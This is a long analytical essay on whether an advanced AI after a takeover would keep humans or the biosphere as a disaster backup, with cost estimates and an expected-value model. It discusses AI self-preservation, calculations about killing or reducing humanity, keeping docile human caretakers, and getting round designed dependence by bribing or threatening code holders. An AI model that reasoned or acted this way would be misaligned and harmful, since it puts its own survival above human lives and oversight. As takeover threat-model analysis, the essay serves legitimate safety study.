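A defender of the argument can base the best reply on that column. Living things don't run the AI's software or contain its chips, so something that disables every machine may leave them unharmed. They also copy themselves without factories. The planetary scientist Robin Wordsworth has observed that even the simplest bacterium can grow, which no machine we have built can do (described in Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy*, 2025). A common gut bacterium can copy itself in about an hour with only sugar, salts and water. Life has lasted for roughly four billion years, whereas the evidence about machines in space covers about 50 years.

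The last of these points is weaker than it sounds, because only a planet where life survived could have anyone on it to observe life's record of survival. Sloan and colleagues' calculation that sterilising the Earth would require boiling its oceans is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on our having survived.

The point about design is much stronger, but an AI could vary its machines too. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends "replication or diversity" for critical computations on satellites. Replication means doing the same calculation several times, and diversity means doing it in different ways, so that one flaw doesn't spoil every result. The CrowdStrike update didn't affect Macs because they ran different software. An AI could keep a second group of machines with different chips, a different operating system and no connection to the first.

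How much people would add as a backup depends on how many machine-only faults a second group of machines would escape. As a made-up example, the 0.1% shared risk could consist of 0.04% from disasters that destroy the machines and kill the people, and 0.06% from faults that affect only machines. If people would restore the AI after half of these faults, the total risk would fall to 0.07%. If a second group of machines would escape 90% of the faults, the risk would fall to 0.046% without people and 0.043% with them. If the second group would escape only half, either backup alone would reduce the risk to 0.07%, and both together would reduce it to 0.055%.

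The value of a machine backup therefore depends largely on how different an AI can make its machines from one another. If it designs both groups of machines, both may contain the same mistake, especially one that it doesn't know how to look for. Reser describes a similar danger at companies where AI writes both products and parts of their safety checks. If the AI's knowledge is out of date, its new code may repeat old assumptions, and tests based on the same assumptions will pass it. The best reason for an advanced AI to keep people as a backup is that evolution produced them without the AI's help, so they are much less likely to share its mistakes.

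The advantage is limited because living things and machines on the same planet share some causes of failure. A large enough impact would destroy both, and a war between people and machines might too. People also have weaknesses that machines lack. A pandemic could kill the AI's human repairers without damaging the machines, and if the repairers all lived in one place, the AI could lose them all at once to a fire or a revolt.

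### Frozen life

An AI that wanted some of life's advantages with fewer resources might store living things instead of maintaining a biosphere. Kelly's *The Forever Book* compares how life stores itself to compression, describing a seed as the smallest complete version of an organism, able to lie dormant and grow later. Some seeds stay viable for decades or a century, and a few date palm seeds have sprouted after about 2,000 years.

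Seed banks have already restored lost collections. After war cut scientists off from a seed bank near Aleppo, they withdrew duplicates from the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in 2015, planted them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later sent fresh seeds back. Future Timeline's *Engineers design "lunar ark" to save Earth's species* (2021) describes a University of Arizona team's proposal for a far larger store, a solar-powered vault on the Moon with frozen seeds, spores, sperm and eggs from 6.7 million species. Storing only genomes would take less room, and Scientific American's *Noah's Spaceship* suggests that a small satellite could carry those of every species on Earth.

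None of these stores could restore a biosphere today. A genome does nothing without a living cell, and biologists who made bacteria with synthetic genomes had to put the DNA into existing cells. Frozen embryos come closer. A child was born in 2025 from an embryo frozen in 1994, but a woman carried the pregnancy, and nobody has yet grown a mammal from embryo to birth outside a mother's body. Animals grown in an artificial womb would also have no parents to learn from, as *Goal retention AGI or ASI* points out. Many microbes won't grow in a laboratory, and no one knows how to assemble a forest from its separate species.

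Better technology could remove these obstacles, but a frozen store would still depend on somebody to thaw it. *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018), a paper on mathematical logic, proposes that computers and robots keep frozen embryos, including human ones, through thousands of years of extreme global warming and then repopulate the Earth. That plan, in which machines are the backup for life, would work after a disaster that killed people but spared machines. If a disaster stopped every machine, the freezers would warm up and the embryos would die, and only life that was already growing could carry on. The store would therefore be useless in the one case where the AI needed living things to rescue it.

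### Where life still adds protection

An AI that still depends on human labour can't replace people with any of these measures, because people have to install the blocking devices and spare transformers, and read the glass archives.

Once robots can maintain the existing infrastructure, spare transformers and local power would protect the AI from most storms without human help. People would still be its only source of new chips, and they could restart the robots after a fault that disabled all of them. The repair version is most plausible at this stage.

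For a self-sufficient AI with all its sites on Earth, people would be most useful as a backup against unforeseen hazards that act on something machines have and living things lack. Examples include a software fault that spreads to every site, a defect in a material used in every chip that might show up only after 30 years, and a hostile AI that attacks other AI systems but ignores people. Unforeseen hazards that work through heat, blast or intense radiation would probably harm people too, as would anything that ruined the air or the food supply.

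Self-sufficient sites on the Moon and beyond would remove most of an AI's remaining need for life as a backup against natural disasters, but a fault in a design they shared could still affect them all. People could help in that case only if they could reach a machine and a clean copy of the AI, and wanted to restart it. The rest of the biosphere would matter only if people had also died out and every machine had stopped.

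## Count what keeping life would cost the AI, and how much life it would keep

An AI might keep a backup it will probably never use if the backup takes almost no resources and can't hurt it. The last premise of the argument is that the AI's gain from keeping life outweighs the resources and danger involved. The amount of material required could be tiny if the AI keeps people in sealed habitats, or enormous if it leaves them a living planet. The danger is harder to reduce, because people who could rescue the AI could also switch it off or build a rival.

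### What a person costs

Turchin, whose *Message to Any Future AI* tries to talk a hostile AI out of killing everyone, estimates what it would take to house humanity in space. By Turchin's figures, the International Space Station has a mass of 300 tonnes and supports six people, or 50 tonnes each. An AI could presumably build more efficiently, so Turchin allows ten tonnes per person and about 100 billion tonnes for everyone. The Earth has a mass of 6 × 10²¹ tonnes and makes up about half of the easily available solid matter in the inner solar system. Humanity's share would therefore be

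10¹¹ / (1.2 × 10²²) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹²,

or about one part in 120 billion.

The arithmetic is right, and so is the claim about the Earth, since Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon together have almost exactly the same mass as the Earth. But ten tonnes per person is probably too little, because the space station gets its food from the Earth, and the Earth's magnetic field shields it from much of the radiation found in deep space. Engineers at a 1975 NASA summer study designed a settlement for 10,000 people with a mass of about 1,000 tonnes per person, nearly all of it shielding. Even at that figure, eight billion people would need less than one part in a billion.

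These fractions are misleading for a young AI, which doesn't own the inner solar system. At $200 a kilogram, the launch price that Google's engineers hope for by about 2035, putting 100 billion tonnes into orbit would cost more than 150 times the world's yearly economic output. An AI could build the habitats from asteroids instead, but launching only the people, at 60 kg each, would still cost nearly $100 trillion. Leaving them on Earth would be far cheaper at this stage. Turchin accepts that human bodies would be relatively more valuable to an early AI, as a convenient source of fuel and building material, and that the estimate is most reassuring about an AI that has already spread into space.

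The estimate also covers only the resources needed to keep people alive, not the benefit of doing so. Turchin supposes that people might be worth 1% of all the resources an AI could ever use, counting every possible use for people. If that were true, they would be worth about a billion times the resources needed to keep them alive. But the 1% is a guess, and most of the uses it counts have nothing to do with restoring the AI after a disaster.

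### What a living planet costs

The habitats would hold people and whatever they ate, but not rainforests, coral reefs or most of the animals that the evolution version relies on. The biosphere is a thin layer on the Earth's surface, but to keep it, an AI would have to leave the whole planet in place, which is half of the matter in Turchin's total. Turchin says this way of preserving humanity would take the most resources, but recommends it anyway, partly because the Earth's strong gravity makes it harder to mine than asteroids. Taking the whole planet apart would require about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week, so an AI that could not yet collect a large share of the Sun's light would have little use for the Earth as raw material.

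Some writers expect a very advanced AI to surround the Sun with solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere. This would freeze the Earth unless the AI left a gap for sunlight to reach it. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* puts the Earth's share of the Sun's light at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77. Arnault doesn't send strangers $77 just because he would hardly notice the loss, and Yudkowsky expects an AI to be no more generous.

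This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI would spare the Earth just because doing so would take few of its resources. It is a weaker answer to the backup argument, in which the AI gets something in return. Arnault might well pay $77 for fire insurance, but he would still want to know whether the policy would ever pay out and whether another insurer would cover the same fire for $5.

Keeping life also restricts what the AI can do on Earth. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point out that machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where people need machines to survive. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, pressures and radiation levels, and a large enough change in any of these would kill them. Critch and Krueger conclude that an AI able to transform the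 planet unstoppably would probably make it unliveable unless somebody took care to prevent this, just as a randomly chosen planet would probably be unliveable. The comparison seems too strong, because the AI would start with a habitable Earth and might have no reason to change most of it. But changes that continue in one direction for long enough will cross one of these limits.

Heat is a good example. The Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much power from the Sun as people now use. Suppose the AI's industry runs on nuclear power, or on energy beamed down from space, and doubles every year, roughly the rate Binder calculated for a fully automated economy. After six years, its waste heat would equal about 1% of the absorbed sunlight and would warm the planet by roughly 0.7 °C. After 13 years, the average temperature would be about 80 °C. Many machines could work at that temperature, but people,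 crops and forests would have died well before then. An AI that wanted to keep them alive would have to stop expanding its industry on Earth after a few doublings, or move its new factories into space.

### What a delay costs

Moving the factories would take time, and for an AI with ambitions beyond the solar system, the delay may be the main drawback. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt estimated, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. The expansion of the universe slowly carries distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that started later would reach fewer of them, but Greenblatt thinks a delay of this length would lose it well under a billionth of what it could eventually obtain. The AI would give up more to keep the Earth in good condition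 than to keep people in shelters, though probably still less than a billionth. It might give up a trillionth to keep people only as computer simulations of their brains.

These fractions are tiny because Greenblatt divides by everything the AI might ever own. An AI racing other AIs would instead compare itself with its rivals. If every AI's industry doubles each year, one that pauses for a month ends up with about 6% less industry than a rival that doesn't, and it might lose a war as a result. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. He also thinks a climate wrecked by rapid industrial growth is a more plausible cause of death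 than a Dyson sphere.

A very patient AI might not mind the delay, but it would also have a motive to save the Sun's fuel, and the Earth would freeze if it did. In a draft that LessWrong's moderators judged below their standard for new users, SC2_Alexandros (2025) argues that an AI planning for trillions of years would treat the Sun's hydrogen as a fuel reserve and try to burn it more slowly. By the draft's formula, removing half of the Sun's mass would cut its brightness to about an eleventh and make it last nearly six times as long. These figures are rough because the formula is for stars at least twice as massive as the Sun, and nobody knows how to remove the mass. The reasoning still matters for the evolution version, which needs an AI patient enough to wait tens of millions of years for a new intelligent species.

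### People as a threat

For an AI that people could still defeat, the materials it would give up by sparing them hardly matter. Turchin estimates that being switched off would be a billion times worse for such an AI than going without the atoms in human bodies. Soares adds that people who could build one superintelligence could build another, which might be strong enough to threaten the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching all of them forever.

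Turchin has three replies. An AI that tried to kill everyone would provoke much fiercer resistance, and people might switch it off before it succeeded. It could protect itself by building infrastructure that no human weapon could damage, after which it would have no need to kill anyone. Until then, it could get what it wanted by trade, for example by selling treatments for ageing. Christiano similarly thinks that a moderately advanced machine civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources and have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from people. Another commenter on Soares's essay observes that even several superintelligent police officers for every human being would need few resources compared with what the human needs to live.

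These replies are convincing for an AI that merely tolerates people, but much less so for one that keeps people as a backup, because the machines policing them would fail in the same disaster as the AI. The people must also know how to repair or build an AI, and anyone who knows that could build a different one. The AI could make people almost harmless by taking away their laboratories, chip factories and engineering schools, but nobody could then rebuild it.

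Turchin also argues from option value, the value of not taking an irreversible step while one may still learn something relevant. If an AI killed people and later discovered that it needed them, it couldn't bring them back. Waiting looks safer because the AI could still kill them later if it found a reason to.

But waiting is risky if people could destroy the AI in the meantime, and that loss would be irreversible too. A yearly risk of one in 100,000 adds up to about 10% over 10,000 years. In the made-up example from the comparison of backups, people lowered the AI's chance of total loss from 0.1% to 0.07% a century. A one-in-100,000 yearly chance that people would destroy the AI would add about 0.1% a century, more than three times the reduction they provided. Nobody knows the real figures, so the example shows only that even a small risk from people could outweigh the protection they provide.

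Turchin's own advice also shows that the appeal to irreversibility does little to protect people. Turchin asks an AI that must kill humanity to freeze people's brains first, or at least to scan them and store the data. An AI that did this would keep many of its options open, but nobody would be left alive to repair anything.

Fear could lead to war even if each side would prefer peace. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a model by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein in which people and AI are in something like a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, for illustration, that each side gets three points if both hold back and one point if both attack, while a lone attacker gets four and its victim none. Attacking gains a side one point whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with one point instead of three. If attacking would also destroy a backup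 the AI values, the AI would have reason to hold back only if the backup were worth more to it than that extra point. The backup also wouldn't make people less afraid of the AI, so they might attack first.

### How many people, and which species

If the AI decides to keep a backup, it has a reason to keep whatever the backup requires, which may not include most people now alive. *An appeal to AI superintelligence: reasons not to preserve*, a LessWrong post replying to a plea for humanity's survival, grants that some of the plea's arguments are valid reasons to keep some people, but not nearly as many as are alive now.

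The number of people the AI would need to keep depends on the version of the argument. Repairing a few sites with stored spare parts might take thousands of people. Conservation biologists have long used 500 breeding adults as a rough minimum for a population to stay genetically healthy over the long run, though some now recommend more. A community of 5,000 would meet the 500-adult minimum and be less than one in a million of the people alive today.

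Rebuilding would take many more people. If Cotra is right that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI, and those people need farmers, doctors, teachers and children, the AI might have to keep a few hundred million alive. This version protects the most people, but it could still leave more than nine in ten unprotected.

The evolution version of the argument doesn't require people. An AI that relied on it might even prefer a biosphere without them, since people could switch off a data centre or build a rival AI. The AI wouldn't need most species either. Defenders of the argument cite life's recovery from the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs as evidence that life is a reliable backup, and life recovered then despite losing three out of four species. Variety helps an ecosystem cope with the next shock, so the AI would have some reason to keep a wide range of species, but hardly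 any reason to save a particular one, such as a frog that lives in one valley.

The backup argument protects people's health and happiness no better than it protects their numbers. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people would only slow down an AI that was designing an experiment or building a power plant. In chess, for example, a person and an AI together play better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. A companion page, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, adds that even an AI with some use for humans would choose those who needed the fewest resources to feed and did the job best, and these would not be the people alive today. Chess is a poor model for the backup argument, which depends on people being useful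 when the AI can't function. But the point about selection holds, because an AI that kept people to make repairs would have no reason to keep anyone who was too old, too ill or unwilling to help.

Reducing eight billion people to a small crew would also be dangerous for the AI. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects people to fight back if AI-driven industry begins to kill them, so he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, with little in between. If he is right, an AI that tried to keep 5,000 people and remove the rest would probably start a war, and might lose the engineers it meant to save. Leaving everyone alone could be safer for a while. The AI could also shrink the population over several generations by limiting births, which would take longer but give people less reason to fight.

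### Too docile to be useful

In *Living with AGI*, A. Nobody's AI keeps its caretakers few, comfortable and obedient. The essay's longest discussion of what could go wrong is about children. A. Nobody argues that limiting births works against one of the strongest human drives, and that governments that have tried it have repeatedly provoked resentment. Suppressing the drive with drugs or genetic changes would risk making the caretakers less inventive, just as engineering them to obey would. The AI could instead reward good service with parenthood, but the people it passed over might grow bitter.

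A commenter on the essay finds the same difficulty in the whole plan and calls it "the autonomy paradox". The AI keeps people for their ability to improvise, but people who improvise are hard to control because they question instructions, try things nobody has approved and sometimes ignore the person in charge. Too little control may lead them to rebel, while too much will make them obedient and useless in an emergency. A. Nobody's essay mentions this risk only briefly, as one failure among several, but it is the most serious objection to the plan because the AI can't make its caretakers less dangerous without also making them less useful.

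The commenter suggests keeping several separate groups with different amounts of freedom, which A. Nobody agrees would improve on the original plan. A single disease or failed harvest would be less likely to wipe out all the caretakers, and the AI could see which way of life produced the best repairers. But more groups also mean more chances of revolt. If each of ten groups has a 1% chance of rebelling in a century, independently of the others, the chance that at least one rebels is nearly 10%. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much damage one group could do.

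### Making each side need the other

Later in the same discussion, the commenter proposes "architected mutual dependence" so that people's survival would no longer depend on the AI's goodwill. People would keep control of something the AI needed and could not copy, such as a physical site or a piece of information. Even an AI far more intelligent than any person would then be unable to run for long without human help. If it killed everyone, it would stop running too, so it would have to keep people alive whether or not it valued or trusted them. A. Nobody replies that this is close to the essay's own argument, but the commenter's plan gives people much more power. They could shut the AI down by refusing to help, while A. Nobody's caretakers are protected only by their usefulness.

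This would be a strong protection while it lasted, but an AI that wanted a backup in order to survive would try to end it for the same reason. Suppose that people and the AI each have an independent 1% chance of destruction in a century. If each could restore the other, the chance of losing both would be 0.01%. If neither could survive without the other, that chance would be nearly 2%. The commenter's arrangement would therefore make the AI about 200 times as likely to be lost as it would be with a true backup. A pandemic that wiped out people would also destroy the AI, even if it left every machine unharmed.

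If engineers designed an advanced AI to depend on people, it would probably find a way around that. They could design chips that stop working unless people enter a new code every month, but a self-sufficient AI would make its own chips without that requirement. Before then, it could bribe, trick or threaten the people who held the codes, and it might need only one of them. Designed dependence could still be useful while AI can't make its own hardware, because it would give people time to notice a problem and respond. It could become permanent only if there were some task that machines could never do.

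### An AI with no use for people

A fully developed AI may have no use for people, as repairers, builders or anything else, but people might still live well under it. Being useful has not been good for hens, because farmers keep them in crowded sheds to produce eggs cheaply, and the hens suffer as a side effect. An AI with no use for people would have no reason to breed them, drill them or limit how many children they have. It would need to care only slightly about people for their own sake, because letting them live would take so few of its resources.

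Greenblatt guesses that there is an 85% chance that AIs which had seized power would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. The motive might come from the AIs' training, or from deals with others who cared about humanity, such as aliens. Greenblatt doesn't list needing people after a disaster as a possible source. Christiano finds it plausible that AIs would care a little about people, because people spend money on many things that bring them no advantage. A trillionth of the world's income is only about $100 a year, and people spend vastly more than that on protecting wild places and endangered animals.

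However, an AI that cares slightly about people may not leave them even a small share of its resources. The LessWrong thread *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"* discusses an AI that would like people to survive but would always prefer one more galaxy, so it would face that choice every time and never give people anything. The reply in the thread is that "slight caring" should mean being willing to give up a little in the decisions the AI actually faces, and that an AI unwilling to do so doesn't care enough to count. This defines the term but leaves open how many AIs would meet the definition.

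An AI that cared about people might also preserve something other than the people now alive. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a small motive to preserve people might boil the oceans and keep humanity in a shelter, or store people as simulations. Soares compares such an AI to conservationists who would protect nature but also redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. He thinks an AI that liked people in the same way might replace them with a version it liked better.

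## Put the estimates into one calculation

Keeping life protects the AI against some disasters, but it also exposes the AI to people and takes up resources the AI could use elsewhere. A short formula can weigh these effects against each other. Nobody seems to have published one, so the model below is new, and its inputs are illustrative rather than measured.

### The model

Suppose that the AI gains value at a steady rate of v a year, judged by its own goals. The model needs five more quantities:

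- λ is the yearly rate of events that destroy the AI and all its machine backups.
- q is the chance that life then restores the AI with its goals.
- r is the yearly chance that people end the AI for good.
- c is the share of its value that the AI gives up to keep life.
- d is the discount rate, which measures how quickly the AI's concern for the future fades. At 1% a year, it halves every 69 years.

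The hazards and the machine backups determine λ, the survivors' abilities and wishes determine q, and how the AI keeps people determines c and r.

Without life, the AI has a chance of e^(−λt) of still existing after t years, and it counts value that far ahead at e^(−dt) of its present worth. Adding up v × e^(−(d+λ)t) over all future years gives

v / (d + λ).

The risk of destruction therefore has the same effect as impatience. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, derive the same rule for people. A purely selfish person's discount rate is the sum of two yearly risks, their own death and human extinction, since either would stop them enjoying anything later. For a family that replaces its dead with new children, the rate includes only the risk of extinction. An AI with many copies can likewise replace a lost data centre, so λ should include only events that destroy every copy.

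If the AI keeps life, a share q of these losses become interruptions, so the rate of permanent loss falls to λ(1 − q). People add a risk of r, and the AI keeps only 1 − c of its yearly value. Its total is now

(1 − c)v / (d + λ(1 − q) + r).

Keeping life pays when this is larger than the first total. Cancelling v and multiplying out gives

(1 − c)(d + λ) > d + λ(1 − q) + r,

which simplifies to

λq − r > c(d + λ).

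The left side is how much life reduces the yearly risk, minus how much people increase it. The right side is the value of the resources used, on the same scale.

The formula applies to an AI that no longer needs human labour. If an AI's chips would wear out without people, stopping it within five to seven years, its λ is very roughly 0.2, and people would have to be extremely dangerous for it to do better without them.

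The model also assumes that the AI adds up a separate, discounted reward for each year. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), well-known theorems about power-seeking make the same fairly specific assumption. It would not fit, for example, an AI that wanted to keep an unbroken record of the weather, because that AI would gain little from a rescue after a gap.

### Three cases

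Case A is a young AI with few sites. Case B is a mature AI that has many backups and keeps people in habitats, using about the amount of resources that Turchin calculated. In case C, the same AI leaves the whole Earth alone, and so gives up half of the easily available solid matter in the inner solar system.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| λ, yearly rate of total loss | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
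| q, chance of rescue | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| d, discount rate | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| c, share of value given up | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.5 |
| λq, yearly risk removed | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| c(d + λ), cost of resources | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keeping life pays if r is below | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹¹ | Never pays |

In case A, the protection is worth about 5,000 times as much as the resources used to preserve life. If preserving life took a thousand times as many resources, the limit on r would fall only from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁵. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on whether people have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of ending the AI. That limit is strict for this kind of AI, because an AI with so few sites that it expects to lose them all once in 10,000 years is probably also easy to switch off. Even if people were harmless, they would raise the AI's total only from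 99.0 to 99.5 years' worth of value.

In case B, the protection is worth a million times as much as the resources given up for it, but r must stay below one in 100 billion (10⁻¹¹) a year. Christiano suggested that a moderately advanced machine civilisation could keep people with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble. Whether that is low enough depends on the period his figure covers. With d at one in a million, roughly the next million years matter to this AI. If the figure covers that whole period, r is about 10⁻¹⁵ a year and the AI clearly gains by keeping people. If it is the chance in each year, r is about 10⁻⁹, which is 100 times too high.

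Case C fails by a factor of 50,000. Even if rescue were certain, it would still fail unless disasters were also at least 1,000 times as frequent. The formula implies that preserving life is worthwhile only if q is larger than c, whatever the values of λ, d and r. An AI with a 1% chance of rescue should therefore never permanently give up more than 1% of its value for it, however patient it is and however often disasters strike.

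The result depends on c, and half is the right value only for an AI that never leaves the inner solar system and values all matter equally. If the AI had 50,000 such systems, the Earth would be about a hundred-thousandth of its resources, and leaving it alone would roughly break even if people were harmless. But an AI spread over 50,000 systems would also be much harder to destroy, so life on Earth would be less useful to it as a backup.

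All three cases leave out the risk to the AI of trying to get rid of people. If an attempt had a 1% chance of destroying the AI, the limit on r would triple in case A, to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and rise a thousandfold in case B, to 10⁻⁸. That would protect people very well, but because they could fight back rather than because they could make repairs.

We also can't use the formula to predict what an AI will do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that an agent may have scruples it won't abandon even for a great gain. An AI might refuse to kill people even if the calculation favoured killing them, or neglect them even if it favoured keeping them alive.

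### Patience and delay

The formula so far is for immediate rescue. If rescue takes D years, the AI values it only e^(−dD) times as much as immediate rescue, so q has to be multiplied by that factor. The table gives the factor for a one-year repair, the 5,000 years in which Jehn thinks people might rebuild from hunting and gathering, and two periods in which a new intelligent species might evolve.

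| Delay | d = 1% | d = one in a million | d = one in 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 years | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| 10 million years | Effectively zero | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.90 |
| 66 million years | Effectively zero | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.52 |

With d at one in a million, a delay of ten million years divides q by about 22,000. Such an AI seems extraordinarily patient by human standards, since its concern for the future takes 693,000 years to halve, but it still places almost no value on a species that has yet to evolve. The evolution version needs an AI at least a hundred times more patient. The rebuilding version needs much less patience, though a discount rate of 1% is enough to make it fail.

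Growiec and Prettner report that models of whole economies typically use a discount rate of about 5% a year, and that experiments on individuals find an average of about 33%. At 5%, an outcome counts half as much for every 14 years it is delayed. Nobody knows what rate an advanced AI would have. It might have no built-in impatience at all, but any risk that life can't protect it from, such as a stronger rival AI, would still have the same effect as a higher d. Growiec and Prettner find this effect in people too, and call it a paradox. The more seriously people take the risk of extinction, the less reason they have to invest in a future they may not reach.

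Today's language models are a poor guide to how patient an advanced AI would be. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The models seemed more patient than people. A delayed payment lost half its value after 400 to 625 days for the models and after 77 days for people. But this patience disappeared when the researchers varied the sums. When one small model had to explain its reasoning before answering, it chose $31 immediately over $620 a week later, and cited inflation as a concern about waiting.

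The team also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline one to five years away. The small model at the centre of the study chose the sum that would arrive too late about half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option was listed first. The best models, including GPT-5.4, were right at least 95% of the time. In similar experiments in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025), some models chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future. We can't predict how an AI would plan for the next million years from a preference that changes with the wording of a prompt.

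Some goals come to an end. As *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes of an AI sent to fetch coffee, survival is then useful only until the task is done. For a goal that lasts T years, with no discounting, immediate rescue and little chance of disaster within that time, keeping life pays roughly when

(λq − r) × T / 2 > c.

In case A, this holds for any task longer than about 15 days if people are harmless. The delay before repair is a more serious obstacle. An AI with a ten-year project might want engineers who could repair it in a month, but it would gain nothing from a civilisation that needed 5,000 years to do it.

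Even what counts as seeking power depends on the discount rate. In the mathematical models of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an agent that cares only about the next step gains the most power by moving to where it has the most immediate choices. For an agent that doesn't discount the future, staying put can be as good as any other action. So besides knowing that an AI wants to survive or gain power, we need to know how much it discounts the future.

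### Keeping the option open

The model assumes that the AI knows what life is worth to it, but a real AI would still be learning. In *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, a letter posted on LessWrong, Miller, Häggström and colleagues (2023) ask a future AI to spare humanity partly because it may later discover a reason to want people. They point out that an AI that plans to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now. Chakrabarti (2025) extends this plea to the biosphere in *Epistle to the Successor*, an updated version of their letter.

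This argument can justify sacrifices that the backup argument can't. Suppose the AI in case C expects to learn within 1,000 years whether life has some important use, and sees a 1% chance of finding one worth 10% of everything it will ever gain. Keeping that option is then worth 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1% of its total. The next 1,000 years make up about 0.1% of that total, so giving up half of their value would lose 0.05%. That leaves a net gain of 0.05%, so the AI should leave the Earth alone for now as long as the chance that people put an end to the AI in those 1,000 years is below 0.05%.

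In this example, waiting is no longer worthwhile for the AI after about 2,000 years, even if people are harmless. A commenter on the 2023 letter, answering in the role of an AI with no interest in humanity, says it would probably keep people until it knew they weren't useful, but warns, "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long". Turchin would like the AI to postpone irreversible acts until it has finished improving itself and has a complete model of the universe. That could take much longer than 2,000 years, so the AI would have to expect a larger benefit to justify the wait. A young AI would also lose more by waiting, because it could have used the resources to grow.

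The AI might use fewer resources to keep the option if it stored life instead of letting it live. Turchin estimates that a few milligrams of advanced computing material could hold the information about humanity, and suggests that an AI in a hurry to expand could copy human minds, use the Earth, and recreate it later when materials were easier to obtain. Chakrabarti replies that reviving life might take more resources than preserving it, and that people would be less inclined to trust an AI that had destroyed and then revived them. The letter includes a request that, if the AI is determined to go ahead anyway, it first make sure it can restore the Earth to its earlier state.

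That condition would be hard to meet, because an AI could easily fail to record something that later proved important. But an AI that met it could study humanity or revive it for some new purpose, so it would have most of the option value without any living people. A good archive might therefore be enough for an AI that only wanted to keep its options open, although an AI that wanted a backup would need living people to rescue it. In a letter that Turchin reprints, Vladimir Slepnev raised the related objection that arguments from humanity's intellectual value would save only a handful of people "as lab rats".

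### Hazards that nobody has foreseen

The λ of one in a billion in case B is lower than anyone could know with confidence. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) explains why, using a safety report that puts the risk of some disaster at 10⁻⁹. If there is a 10% chance that the right figure is 10⁻⁶, the overall estimate should be

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

about a hundred times the report's figure. When an estimate is this low, most of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong.

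An AI that made the same correction to λ would find its backup a hundred times as valuable, which in case B would raise the limit on r from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁹. But it would also have to correct r. If it had calculated that people posed a risk of only 10⁻¹² a year, a 10% chance that the true risk was 10⁻⁶ would raise its estimate to 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the new limit. Uncertainty therefore favours keeping life only if the AI is more likely to have overlooked a danger to its machines that people would survive than a danger from people themselves.

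The Earth's long survival can't rule out large hazards, because only a planet that survived can have observers. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, used the ages of planets to try to avoid this bias. If catastrophes were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed relatively late. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes destroy a planet like ours no more than once in a billion years on average. A reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, says that a fundamental error invalidates this conclusion.

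Even if the limit is right, it applies to events that destroy the Earth, which would leave nobody to restore the AI. λ covers events that destroy machines but spare life, and these could be much more common without contradicting the planets' ages.

### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

A very small chance of rescue might still seem worth having if the AI had trillions of years of value to lose. This resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that we should try to believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. Turchin openly relies on this kind of reasoning and defends it against two objections.

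The first objection is that an AI could protect itself from manipulation by ignoring small chances of huge payoffs. Turchin replies that some of the chances aren't small. For example, multiplying a 50% chance that the AI is living in a simulation by a 10% chance that the simulation is a test of its behaviour and a 10% chance that the test is mainly about how it treats people gives 0.5%, far more than the millionth of its resources that Turchin asks it to spend on people. But these figures are guesses, and an AI that spared people because it feared it was being tested would not be keeping them as a backup, so the 0.5% can't be added to q.

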